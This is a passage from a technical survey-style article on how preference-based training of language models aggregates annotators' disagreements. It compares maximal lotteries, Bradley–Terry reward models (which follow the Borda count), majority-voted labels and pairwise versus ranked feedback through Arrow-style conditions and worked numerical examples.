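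Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from a base model. The game still has a single solution with this penalty, but that solution is no longer the maximal lottery. With two responses, if a share x of annotators prefers the first, the trained model's odds of returning it are the base model's odds multiplied by e^((x − 1/2)/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the base model returns the first response 10 percent of the time. A 51 percent majority for that response raises its probability to only 11 percent, and a 70 percent majority raises it to only 45 percent. Without the penalty, either majority would raise it to 100 percent.

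The penalty also makes it harder to claim that people count equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues liken a pretrained model to a lottery over the people who wrote its training data, in which those who wrote more text have more influence. The closer the final model stays to the pretrained one, the more of this unequal influence remains.

Near-duplicates cause another difficulty. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding an exact copy of a response does not disturb a maximal lottery, but adding an almost identical response can, no matter how small the difference. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. According to the same survey, under a standard model of how people choose, maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee for annotators' total welfare among rules that use only anonymous pairwise labels.

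### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a trained language model reaches the maximal lottery. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for its favourite colour among red, green and blue. The annotators were members of a simulated population. For each of 2,048 labels, the experimenters drew one member and two colours, then recorded which colour that member preferred. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and standard reinforcement learning, and another by self-play.

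| Population | Reward model | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, with probability close to 1 | Blue, with probability close to 1 |
| The same five people without green | Blue, with red close to 0 | Blue, with probability close to 1 |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One arbitrary colour (green in this run), with probability 1 | Each colour about 33 percent of the time |

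In the first population, three of the five people rank blue first, so blue is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count, which reward models tend to follow, gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, both methods choose blue. So adding green, which nobody ranks first, changes the reward model's winner but not the result of self-play.

These results match the theory closely, but the test was easy. The model had to choose among three single-word answers to one prompt. The self-play copy also had an advantage because its rewards came directly from the percentages in the dataset, while the other copy's rewards came from a reward model trained on the labels. Self-play trained for 30 epochs and the other method for 4, and a tenth of each self-play batch sampled the three colours evenly. The experiment shows that self-play can find a known maximal lottery, but not how well it works when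 the preference model has to predict how people would compare unfamiliar answers.

For more realistic tasks, Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two earlier studies of text summaries, in which NLHF or related methods beat their reward-model baselines. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries, so these studies provide evidence of quality according to one judge, but little evidence about whether the method settles disagreements among people as the theory predicts.

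### Is it the only rule that avoids Arrow's theorem?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that avoids Arrow's impossibility. This is too strong. The result in their appendix assumes continuity, convexity, symmetry and other technical conditions, and without some of these, other rules also avoid the impossibility.

Brandl and Brandt give an example in which Sen's rule, applied to lotteries instead of responses, meets all the conditions. In this example, annotators may have any complete and transitive preferences over lotteries, and the collective preference only has to leave an unbeaten lottery in every set closed under mixing. The rule still gives every annotator a veto. Brandl and Brandt exclude it because the resulting preference violates continuity and convexity. They leave open whether their theorems need the symmetry condition.

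Random dictatorship is a more serious competitor. It picks an annotator at random and returns her favourite response. Despite its name, it treats all annotators alike, and none of them controls the result. It never returns a response that everyone ranks below another, and its result for a set of responses depends only on how annotators rank that set. But it does not come from a collective preference with a skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which is the kind required. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two responses, random dictatorship returns the first 60 percent of the time. Under a preference of the required kind, either always returning the first response would be the only best choice, or all mixtures of the two would be equally good.

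Random dictatorship can also choose a lottery when every annotator prefers another. Suppose three annotators report adbc, bdca and cdab. Random dictatorship returns a, b and c with equal probability and never returns d. Each annotator prefers d to two of those three, so if she judges lotteries by comparison, she prefers a guarantee of d to this lottery. The maximal lottery returns d, which is the Condorcet winner. Whether this counts against random dictatorship depends on whether annotators judge lotteries this way. If they care only about getting their favourite, none of them would prefer d to the lottery.

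Independence also applies to the collective preference, not to the probabilities in the maximal lottery. In the delegates' example, the maximal lottery over A and B alone always returns A. When C becomes available, A and B each have probability 1/6, although nobody has changed her mind about them. The colour experiments did not reveal this because their test of independence used a population with a Condorcet winner. In the cyclic population, red beats green by two to one, so removing blue would raise red's probability from one third to one. A developer therefore cannot rely on independence to keep the relative frequency of two responses fixed.

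The uniqueness claim holds in a narrower form. Only one anonymous rule satisfies strong Pareto optimality and independence when annotators judge lotteries by comparison, the domain of their preferences is rich, there are at least five responses, and the result must be a collective preference of Fishburn's kind over all lotteries. A maximal lottery is the best choice under that rule.

### Majorities and minorities

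A maximal lottery returns a mixture of responses when majorities cycle, but disagreement alone does not produce a mixture. If 51 percent of annotators prefer one of two responses and 49 percent prefer the other, the lottery always returns the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this leaves almost half the population unrepresented and that a tiny change in opinion can completely reverse the result.

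Population-proportional alignment requires a response's probability to be at least some positive fraction α of the share of annotators who rank it first. Maximal lotteries fail this for every α. Suppose 11 percent of annotators rank one of ten responses first, 9 percent rank another first, and 10 percent rank each of the remaining eight first. If each group splits evenly on every pair of the other responses, the response with 11 percent beats all the others head to head, so it gets all the probability and they get none.

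Kim and colleagues also show that a minority can gain a lot by misreporting. Their example amounts to 24 annotators, of whom 10 rank a first, 6 rank b first and 8 rank c first, with each group evenly split on the order of the other two responses. Response a beats both others, so the maximal lottery always returns it. If the four annotators whose true ranking is cab report cba instead, b beats a by four votes, a beats c by two, and c beats b by two. The maximal lottery then gives c a probability of one half, up from zero.

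Their own method uses only the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other in each pair. For each response, it finds the smallest share who prefer that response in any comparison. No more than this share of annotators can rank the response first, and the method gives the response a probability proportional to this share. A separate setting can shift probability towards majority winners.

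To test the method, they used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often a film chosen by each method beat one chosen at random, and how small a fraction of its fair share any film received:

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Smallest fraction of a fair share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward-model training | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues, most proportional setting | 59.9% | 0.49 |

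The average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points for reward-model training, 1.2 for NLHF and less than 0.1 for one setting of the new method. So NLHF was manipulable in this test, but much less than reward-model training, the standard approach. Kim and colleagues also trained language models, but compared them only with DPO, so those results are little evidence about NLHF.

Defenders of maximal lotteries can reply that the objection applies to majority rule in general. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both meet their condition and always return a Condorcet winner when one exists. If 60 percent of annotators rank a first and 40 percent rank b first, returning a every time gives b no probability. A developer has to choose between the two goals, and Brandl and Brandt's theorem shows that accepting its conditions means siding with the majority.

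Pairwise labels also limit how proportional a rule can be. If two annotators report abc and cba, every pair ties, and the favourites are a and c. If they report bac and cab, every pair still ties, but the favourites are b and c. A method that uses only the pairwise shares cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot reproduce random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues show that with M responses, no such method can guarantee more than a fraction 2/M of every response's fair share. With 20 responses, that is at most a tenth. Their method did better than this on the film data, but it cannot do so in every case.

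Proportionality can also conflict with what every annotator wants. For the rankings adbc, bdca and cdab, Kim and colleagues' method returns d 40 percent of the time and each of the other responses 20 percent of the time. Annotators who judge lotteries by comparison would all prefer to get d every time.

The case for proportionality also depends on the prompt. If 2 percent of annotators rank first a response that everyone else ranks last, an exactly proportional system shows it to one user in fifty. This adds some welcome variety when users ask for a poem, but when they ask how much of a medicine to take, one in fifty receives an answer that 98 percent of annotators consider the worst available.

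## What a reward model trained on pairwise labels computes

Maximal lotteries use the pairwise results directly, including any cycles. Standard training instead fits one score per response. Its developers usually describe this as statistical estimation, but it also settles disagreements between annotators. A reward model trained on pooled labels follows what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls an implicit aggregation rule. With plentiful labels and no limits on the scores, that rule is the Borda count.

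### From labels to Borda scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r and assumes that an annotator prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. Each label adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the loss. If response a leads response b by 2, a label preferring a adds 0.13 and a label preferring b adds 2.13.

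To find out what this does with disagreement, suppose that every pair appears equally often, that the developer knows the share of annotators P(a, b) who prefer a to b, and that each response can have any score. At the minimum, a small change in r(a) leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(z)) = Σ P(a, z),

where both sums run over all responses z, and a's comparison with itself counts as one half on each side. So the model predicts exactly as many wins for a as the annotators give it.

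The right-hand side is a's Borda score, apart from the extra half. The Borda count adds up pairwise wins, so an annotator ranking three responses gives the best one two points because it beats two others. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so one response gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results already contained the equation. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the Borda result for language models in 2024. The result needs finite scores, which do not exist if, for example, one response wins every label. A small penalty on squared scores keeps them finite. It adds another term that rises with r(a) to the left-hand side, so the order stays the same. Direct preference optimisation minimises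 the same loss, but replaces the score with a multiple of the log of the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. If training can set the model's probabilities freely, this replacement score follows the Borda count too.

### Where independence fails

The colour experiments included a population in which blue was the Condorcet winner but the reward model chose red. Changing three of its five rankings shows which of Arrow's conditions fails:

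| | Two annotators | Three annotators | Red's wins | Blue's wins | Green's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | red, green, blue | blue, red, green | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| After | red, green, blue | blue, green, red | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The three annotators in the second group have moved green above red. No annotator has changed their preference between red and blue, and the panel still prefers blue three to two. Yet the rule ranked red above blue before the change and ranks red below blue after it, so the rule violates independence.

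Before the change, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These scores imply that 58 percent of annotators prefer red to blue, but only 40 percent do. The estimate is too high because the model fits one score per colour to all the labels, and all five annotators prefer red to green while only three prefer blue to green. After the change, the scores imply that 37 percent prefer red to blue.

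Neither profile contains a majority cycle. The majority ordering is blue, red, green before the change and blue, green, red after it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Pourpart, 2026) traces the impossibility for reward models to cycles in the pooled preferences. Cycles explain why every anonymous rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and returns an ordering must violate independence between some profiles. But a Bradley–Terry reward model also violates independence between profiles like these, where majority rule would have met all the conditions.

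The other conditions hold if annotators submit complete rankings. The scores give a social ordering, and the win totals do not depend on who supplied which ranking. Pareto optimality holds because, if everyone prefers a to b, each annotator who ranks b above some other response also ranks a above it. Response a then has all of b's wins plus its wins over b.

In the example, blue is first for three annotators and last for two, while red is nobody's last choice. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses like red, and critics say it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason why trained models can feel like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training. This is a theoretical prediction, and testing it would require separating the effect of the loss from that of the annotators' instructions.

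A small difference in score can cause a large difference in behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting from a base model, the optimal language model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the results to add up to one. Red's score is about 0.3 higher than blue's, so with β = 10 the odds of red against blue grow by a factor of about 21, even though three of the five annotators prefer blue.

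Under this formula, once the scores are fixed, removing green from the available answers would not change the odds of red against blue. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition has the same name but concerns what annotators report, not which answers are available. The reward model violates Arrow's condition before the scores are fixed, because annotators' opinions of green affect the scores of red and blue.

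### Sampling and near-duplicates

In practice a language model generates the responses, so some answers appear more often than others. By Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same source, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against that source, so the developer's choice of source can determine which response scores highest.

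In the profile from before the change, blue's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than red's when the opponent drawn is red or blue, counting a response against itself as a tie. When the opponent is green, red's win rate is 40 points higher than blue's. Red therefore ranks first if green makes up more than 20 percent of the opponents drawn, and blue ranks first if green makes up less.

The Borda result no longer holds if the developer compares some pairs much more often than this kind of sampling would. The fit still matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, but the responses have faced different opponents. In 2020, Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia used unequal numbers of comparisons to construct cases where a Bradley–Terry fit contradicts a consistent majority ordering.

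Near-duplicates change the sampling shares without adding a new answer. Suppose the list contains four wordings of red, four of blue and one of green, all equally likely to be drawn, and annotators are evenly split between wordings of the same colour. Green's share is 11 percent, so blue leads. Adding two more wordings of green raises its share to 27 percent, and red overtakes blue. The number of wordings may depend more on the language model that produced them than on what annotators want.

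Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang formalised this problem in 2025. Their condition requires that adding a near-copy of a response leaves all the existing scores nearly unchanged, and that the near-copy gets nearly the same score as the original. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this condition. They change the loss to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list, so paraphrases share the weight of one region.

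The repair works if similar responses win at similar rates, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity. It also does not restore independence, because red still overtakes blue under these weights when green's region covers more than 20 percent of the space. The ranking now depends on the chosen similarity measure instead of the sampling frequencies.

### When scores come from shared features

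So far, each response has had its own score. A useful reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, a fixed network turns each response into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training chooses only the weights. Ge and colleagues proved that such a linear reward model can violate even Pareto optimality.

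Here is a small case with two features and four responses, where d is almost a copy of c. Two annotators score responses with weights 1 and 4, a third uses weights −1 and 0, and all three label every pair:

| Response | Features | First two annotators | Third annotator | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.86 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
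| d | −0.02, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

All three annotators prefer d to c, but the fitted reward ranks c above d. The weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.32 and 0.22. The reward would rank d above c only if the second weight were more than twice the first.

The annotators split two to one on every pair that includes a or b. The responses in these pairs have very different features, so the choice of weights strongly affects the loss. Responses c and d have such similar features that the loss on their pair is about log 2 per label under any moderate weights. The fit therefore sacrifices accuracy on c and d, where the annotators are unanimous, to fit the disputed pairs better.

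Very large weights could separate c from d, but they would also produce confident predictions on the disputed pairs, which would increase the loss on the dissenting labels. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement restricts the size of the weights, and the directions with the most comparisons or the largest feature differences have the most influence over how the fit distributes them.

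In this case, some linear reward respects every unanimous preference. Any annotator's own weights provide one, since she holds every preference that all annotators share. The failure comes from minimising the loss over linear rewards. If each response had its own free score, minimising the loss on the same labels would put d above c.

Ge and colleagues' own construction uses six responses, three far apart and a near-copy of each. Their theorem covers any nondecreasing convex loss that can go below its value at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The published proof contains an error, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* describes as correctable. The proof gives the larger group of annotators weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c above its near-copy. Putting more weight on the second feature, as in the table, produces the ranking the proof needs.

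#### More flexible models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. Pareto optimality can still fail when the model is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided its parameters are suitably bounded. Their construction uses enough responses to determine the fitted function, then adds a near-copy of one of them where the function slopes the wrong way. It takes 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

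Each model fails on some set of responses, but a sufficiently flexible model can fit any given set freely and avoid the failure there. A real reward model has far more parameters than the models in these examples, but it must also score responses to a huge number of prompts. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks on fixed features and to transformers. The constructions show that such failures are possible, but not how often real training data produce them.

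#### Better-balanced comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy obtain their positive result by changing the data instead. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. A linear reward that minimises the loss satisfies Pareto optimality if these differences have equal length and cover all directions evenly, and if at least two annotators' weights point in different directions.

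The proof relies on the symmetry of the data. For weights of a given size, the loss from one annotator's labels depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the annotator's own, and it falls as that angle shrinks. If the fitted weights went against a direction that everyone prefers, turning them towards that direction could shrink their angle to every annotator's weights at once. This would lower the total loss, so the original weights could not have minimized it.

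Pareto optimality can fail when the differences vary in length, even if their directions are evenly covered. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the labels or collecting more. With perfectly balanced data, the trained model can still rank some pairs against the majority, even when a linear reward could match every majority preference.

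#### When a linear reward is possible at all

A linear reward cannot produce every ordering of responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses with a single feature, equal to 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. A linear reward must rank them abc or cba. The order bca would require b to beat c, a feature difference of −1, and c to beat a, a difference of 2. Twice the first difference plus the second is zero, so no weight can make both reward differences positive. In general, a linear reward can respect a list of strict preferences exactly when no combination of their feature differences with non-negative multipliers, at least one of them positive, adds up to zero.

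When the test fails, the paper allows a correction to each response's linear score and uses linear programming to find the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference. The programme also respects majority preferences, except for some that it drops to break cycles. The right corrections for new responses are unknown, so a second method also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On Machine Deliberation, a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting linear rewards violated 16 percent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than those from linear Bradley–Terry training.

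Ge and colleagues had already proposed a rule that returns a linear reward and satisfies Pareto optimality whenever each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority. The rule needs only the unanimous preferences and the majority's choice on each pair, which a developer can estimate from samples.

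### Majority-voted labels and single labels

Many developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. In the equation for the fitted scores, each P(a, z) becomes 1 if most annotators prefer a and 0 if most prefer z, so the sum is the number of responses that a beats. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) proves that with free scores and complete rankings, this procedure satisfies Pareto optimality, puts a Condorcet winner first and reproduces the majority ordering whenever one exists.

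With majority-voted labels, the reward model ranks blue first in both colour profiles. Independence still fails in other cases, as Arrow's theorem requires. In Condorcet's profile (abc, bca, cab), each response wins one majority contest, so all three tie. If the second annotator switches from bca to bac, a also beats c and has two wins to b's one. Response a therefore moves ahead of b, although no annotator has changed their ranking of those two.

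Majority voting also discards the size of each majority, so a 51 percent majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to majority-voted labels reproduces the majority ordering whenever a linear reward can represent it. Fitting the individual labels does not guarantee this. But any rule that returns a linear reward and depends only on which side has the majority can violate Pareto optimality, because it treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one.

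Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why standard training works well in practice. They argue that a developer usually pays for only one label per pair, so every share is 0 or 1 and the ordinary loss is already the majority-voted one. If one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks it first, and if the labels form a ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

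This guarantee concerns the collected labels, and a single label is weak evidence of what a divided population prefers. Suppose each pair in the first colour profile goes to one randomly chosen annotator. Red is certain to beat green, while blue has a 60 percent chance of beating each of the other two. Red then comes first 40 percent of the time and blue 36 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle and all three tie. Blue, the population's Condorcet winner, therefore comes first less often than red, even though the reward model follows the labels perfectly.

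With free scores, these accidents would differ from prompt to prompt. A real reward model shares parameters across prompts, so it can learn that annotators split 60 to 40 on a certain kind of choice even if each pair has only one label. If annotators are sampled at random from the population, the expected loss is the same as if the developer knew the population shares. So the more the model averages over similar prompts, the more its scores should move back towards the Borda count.

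What a reward model computes also depends on how developers assign prompts to annotators. Xiao and colleagues cite the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, in which an annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If only one person ranks the responses to a prompt, a reward model that can give each response any score copies her ranking. She is in effect a dictator for that prompt, and annotators count equally only in the sense that each has the same chance of being assigned it.

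### Whether Arrow's theorem applies

Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to this kind of training in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). He treats the annotators as voters and asks whether a democratic process could produce the reward. He also uses Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem on individual rights. Suppose annotator 1 has the right to decide between responses a and b, and annotator 2 between c and d. From best to worst, annotator 1 ranks them d, a, b, c and annotator 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. Everyone else also prefers b to c and d to a. Respecting both rights puts a above b and c above d, while Pareto optimality puts b above c and d above a, so every response ranks below another.

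Sen's theorem adds little when annotators count equally, because anonymity already rules out giving one annotator the final say on a pair. It could still matter to a developer who might give up anonymity so that certain people can decide questions about their own lives.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig object to direct applications of this kind. They argue that voting and reward modelling differ in ways that prevent well-known theorems from carrying over immediately, and they restate the standard conditions for reward modelling. Halpern and colleagues also name two differences. First, a reward model must generalise from a few comparisons to new responses, new prompts and people who were never asked. Second, users interact with the final language model, which can behave badly even if the reward model meets every condition.

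Each of these differences affects what Arrow's conditions should mean. Strict independence conflicts with the purpose of a reward model, because an independent rule cannot rank a response that nobody has compared. The final product is a lottery over responses, and a rule that returns a lottery directly does not need a social ordering. But the standard method does produce an ordering, and if annotators may submit complete rankings, it has to handle the profiles in Arrow's proof as well as sparser ones. In that case his theorem applies to the reward model, and the colour example shows the failure it predicts. If a prompt has only one pair of responses, the theorem does not apply to that prompt, because it requires at least three alternatives.

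Another reply is that independence does fail, but that this is not a fault. If labels are noisy evidence about one true score per response, comparisons with a third response help show which of two responses is better. Suppose each pair has ten labels, and a beats b six times, b beats c nine times, and a beats c five times. The direct labels favour a, but b's much better record against c suggests that b is the better response. Bradley–Terry training gives b the higher score, since b has 13 wins and a has 11.

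If nine responses are about equally good and every pair has the same number of labels, the full set of labels estimates the difference between a and b as precisely as 4.5 times as many labels on that pair alone would. An independent rule could not use the labels on other pairs to compare a and b.

If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the population, the conflict with independence also disappears once there are enough labels. As in the Luce model, which makes the same assumption about pairs, majorities never cycle and the Borda ordering matches the majority ordering, so the order of a and b depends only on the share of annotators who prefer a to b. Like a left-to-right structure on rankings, the model's assumption limits the domain to populations in which majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.

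The reply therefore holds only if the annotators' labels reflect noise around a shared set of scores, which a developer can test. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that an annotator prefers a to c equal the odds for a over b multiplied by the odds for b over c. In the first colour profile, the odds are 2 to 3 for red over blue and 3 to 2 for blue over green, so the odds for red over green should be even, but everyone prefers red. If a large population divided like this, such noise could not explain the labels. Bradley–Terry training would still return the Borda ordering, but the statistical argument for using it would no longer hold.

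### A weaker independence condition

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025), Eric Maskin gives a reason to accept the Borda count as a voting rule. He argues that Arrow's independence condition is stronger than necessary and prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. His weaker version requires the collective order of a and b to be the same in two profiles only if each annotator ranks a and b the same way in both and places the same number of alternatives between them.

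The Borda count satisfies this condition. An annotator who ranks *a* above *b* with *k* responses in between gives *a* *k* + 1 more points than *b*. If her order of the two and *k* are the same in both profiles, so is her contribution to *a*'s lead over *b*. When this holds for every annotator, the total lead is also the same, so the Borda count orders *a* and *b* the same way in both profiles.

The colour example does not violate Maskin's condition. The three annotators who prefer blue to red first ranked the colours blue, red, green, and then moved green between blue and red. Maskin sees this as a sign of a stronger preference for blue, so a rule may take it into account under his condition. He also proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with Arrow's other conditions, the conditions in May's theorem and a mild consistency requirement.

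With complete rankings, even sampling of pairs and free scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model therefore meets a full set of Arrow-style conditions while counting every annotator equally. The weak point is the assumption that the number of responses ranked between two others measures how strongly an annotator prefers one to the other. This is more plausible for a short list of distinct election candidates than for a list generated by a language model. If five paraphrases of green lie between blue and red, an annotator adds six points to blue's lead over red, instead of the two she would add if green appeared once, although she feels no more strongly about either color. Maskin's condition does not exclude this, because it compares profiles over the same list of alternatives and does not restrict how that list is drawn up.

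## What pairwise labels leave out compared with longer rankings

The Borda count, majority rule and maximal lotteries use only the share of annotators who prefer one response to another in each pair. A developer who has chosen one of these rules can estimate those shares from single comparisons. Other aims, such as avoiding responses that some people strongly dislike, depend on how each person ranks several responses, which a pool of pairwise labels does not record.

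### Splitting rankings into pairs

Developers collect comparisons either one pair at a time or from a longer list. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* points out that, either way, each annotator sees only a few of the possible responses, and only a few annotators see each response. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. To train InstructGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often convert such rankings into pairwise labels. A ranking of four responses gives 6 labels, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

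Converting rankings into pairwise labels keeps every comparison but usually drops the record of which labels came from the same person. Anonymity requires only that the result stay the same when annotators swap whole reports. Once the labels are pooled, the result also stays the same when two annotators swap a single label. For example, swapping only the labels for a and b turns the reports abc and cba into bac and cab, which is why pairwise shares could not distinguish these two pairs of reports in the earlier discussion of proportionality.

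Pooling can also give annotators unequal weight. Someone who ranks nine responses adds six times as many pairwise labels to the pool as someone who ranks four. Dividing each label's weight by the number of labels from its ranking corrects this, but the developer has to know which labels came from the same ranking.

Splitting rankings into pairs loses only some precision if one set of scores describes everybody. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that, under the Luce model with linear rewards, fitting the pairs and fitting the whole rankings both recover the true scores as the data grow. With enough data, whole rankings give more precise estimates. The loss is more serious when annotators want different things.

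### Indifference or an even split

Suppose half of a population finds response *a* excellent and response *b* useless, and the other half thinks the opposite. In a second population, nobody cares which response they get, so annotators pick at random. Both populations choose response *a* half the time. If each annotator answers only once, the developer can't tell the two populations apart, no matter how many annotators answer.

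In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives every annotator a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the developer may want to treat the two responses differently. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the first response, since for two annotators the products are 4 and 3.

A "no preference" button would separate these two populations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this as a general problem with forced choices, since disagreement in the labels may reflect lasting differences between people, views that a two-way choice cannot express, or both. But the button does not help when everyone has a clear preference on the pairs they see. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract example of this. In a concrete version, half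 of one population wants short answers and half wants long ones, and nobody cares about tone. In the other population, half want a formal tone and half want a casual one, and nobody cares about length.

| What the person wants | Short and formal, or long and casual? | Short and casual, or long and formal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | Short | Short |
| Long answers | Long | Long |
| Formal tone | Short | Long |
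| Casual tone | Long | Short |

Each question splits both populations evenly. If the developer asks everyone both questions and keeps each person's answers together, the two populations are easy to tell apart. People who care about length choose short twice or long twice, while people who care about tone choose one of each. The developer needs to know this to decide how long answers should be, because short answers would divide the people who care about length and make no difference to those who care about tone.

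### What a second comparison reveals

Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that an annotator's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that each annotator's squared weights add up to one, so no annotator cares more overall than another. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, such as "much shorter and slightly more formal".

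Under these assumptions, a developer can recover the population's average weights from one comparison per annotator. Each annotator would welcome half of all possible directions of change, and the average of those directions points the same way as her weights. So the developer can ask each annotator about one random direction and average the directions they accept. The result is the average of everyone's weights times a known constant, which is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

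With only one comparison from each annotator, a developer cannot measure how much people differ. The developer can estimate averages only for quantities that change sign when all of a person's weights do, such as the weights themselves. Spread also depends on the squares of the weights, which keep their sign. A product of two sign-changing quantities keeps its sign too, and two answers from the same person let the developer estimate the average of such products. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of weights. The developer can then penalise responses that divide people, or choose several responses so that most annotators like at least one of them.

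A single graded comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. If annotators report whether they *strongly* prefer the first response, the distribution is again identifiable for almost every threshold that "strongly" might stand for. In the example, half of the people who care about length might strongly prefer a short answer to a long one with the same tone, but nobody who cares only about tone would. The result requires everyone to have the same threshold, which brings back the problem of a shared scale. The developer must also control both the size and the direction of the difference between two responses.

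Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study annotators whose answers are noisy. According to Halpern and colleagues, the paper also assumes linear utilities, but each annotator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with her own scores. Again, one comparison per annotator is not enough to identify the mix of preferences, but two are enough under mild structural conditions. The paper's subtitle includes the term "ternary preferences", and asking an annotator to rank three responses is one way to get several comparisons from her at once. A developer who can identify the mix can train a separate model for each type of annotator. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes extensions of DPO that infer the types and train the models together.

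### Choosing the best of three

Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses gives two pairwise comparisons per annotator, and can also show which responses they see as near-duplicates. Suppose two responses word the same answer differently, a third gives a different answer, and annotators split evenly on every pair. If people who like one wording like the other about equally well, the different answer is the favourite of half the population. If the three responses were unrelated, each would be the favourite of a third. The pairwise shares are 50 percent in both cases, so only the three-way question distinguishes them.

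*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies utilities that follow a joint normal distribution, in which liking one response can go with liking or disliking another. It proves that with three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions fit the same pairwise shares, even ignoring differences that no choice could reveal. Best-of-three choices narrow these down to one. The share of annotators who rank three responses in the order a, b, c equals the share who prefer b to c minus the share who pick b as the best of the three. The developer can calculate the share for each of the six possible rankings this way, and these shares determine the distribution.

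The normal distribution is a strong assumption here. It has a single peak, so it poorly describes two sharply opposed camps with few people in between. Ge and colleagues' result allows almost any distribution of weights but requires utilities to be linear in known features.

Splitting best-of-three choices into pairs would also bias the labels. In the example with two wordings, the different answer wins half the time, and each win produces a label preferring it to the first wording. The first wording wins a quarter of the time, and each win produces the opposite label. When the second wording wins, the choice produces no label comparing the other two. The pool then favours the different answer over the first wording by two to one, although annotators are evenly split between them. Complete rankings avoid this bias because they label every pair.

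### How much average utility a rule can lose

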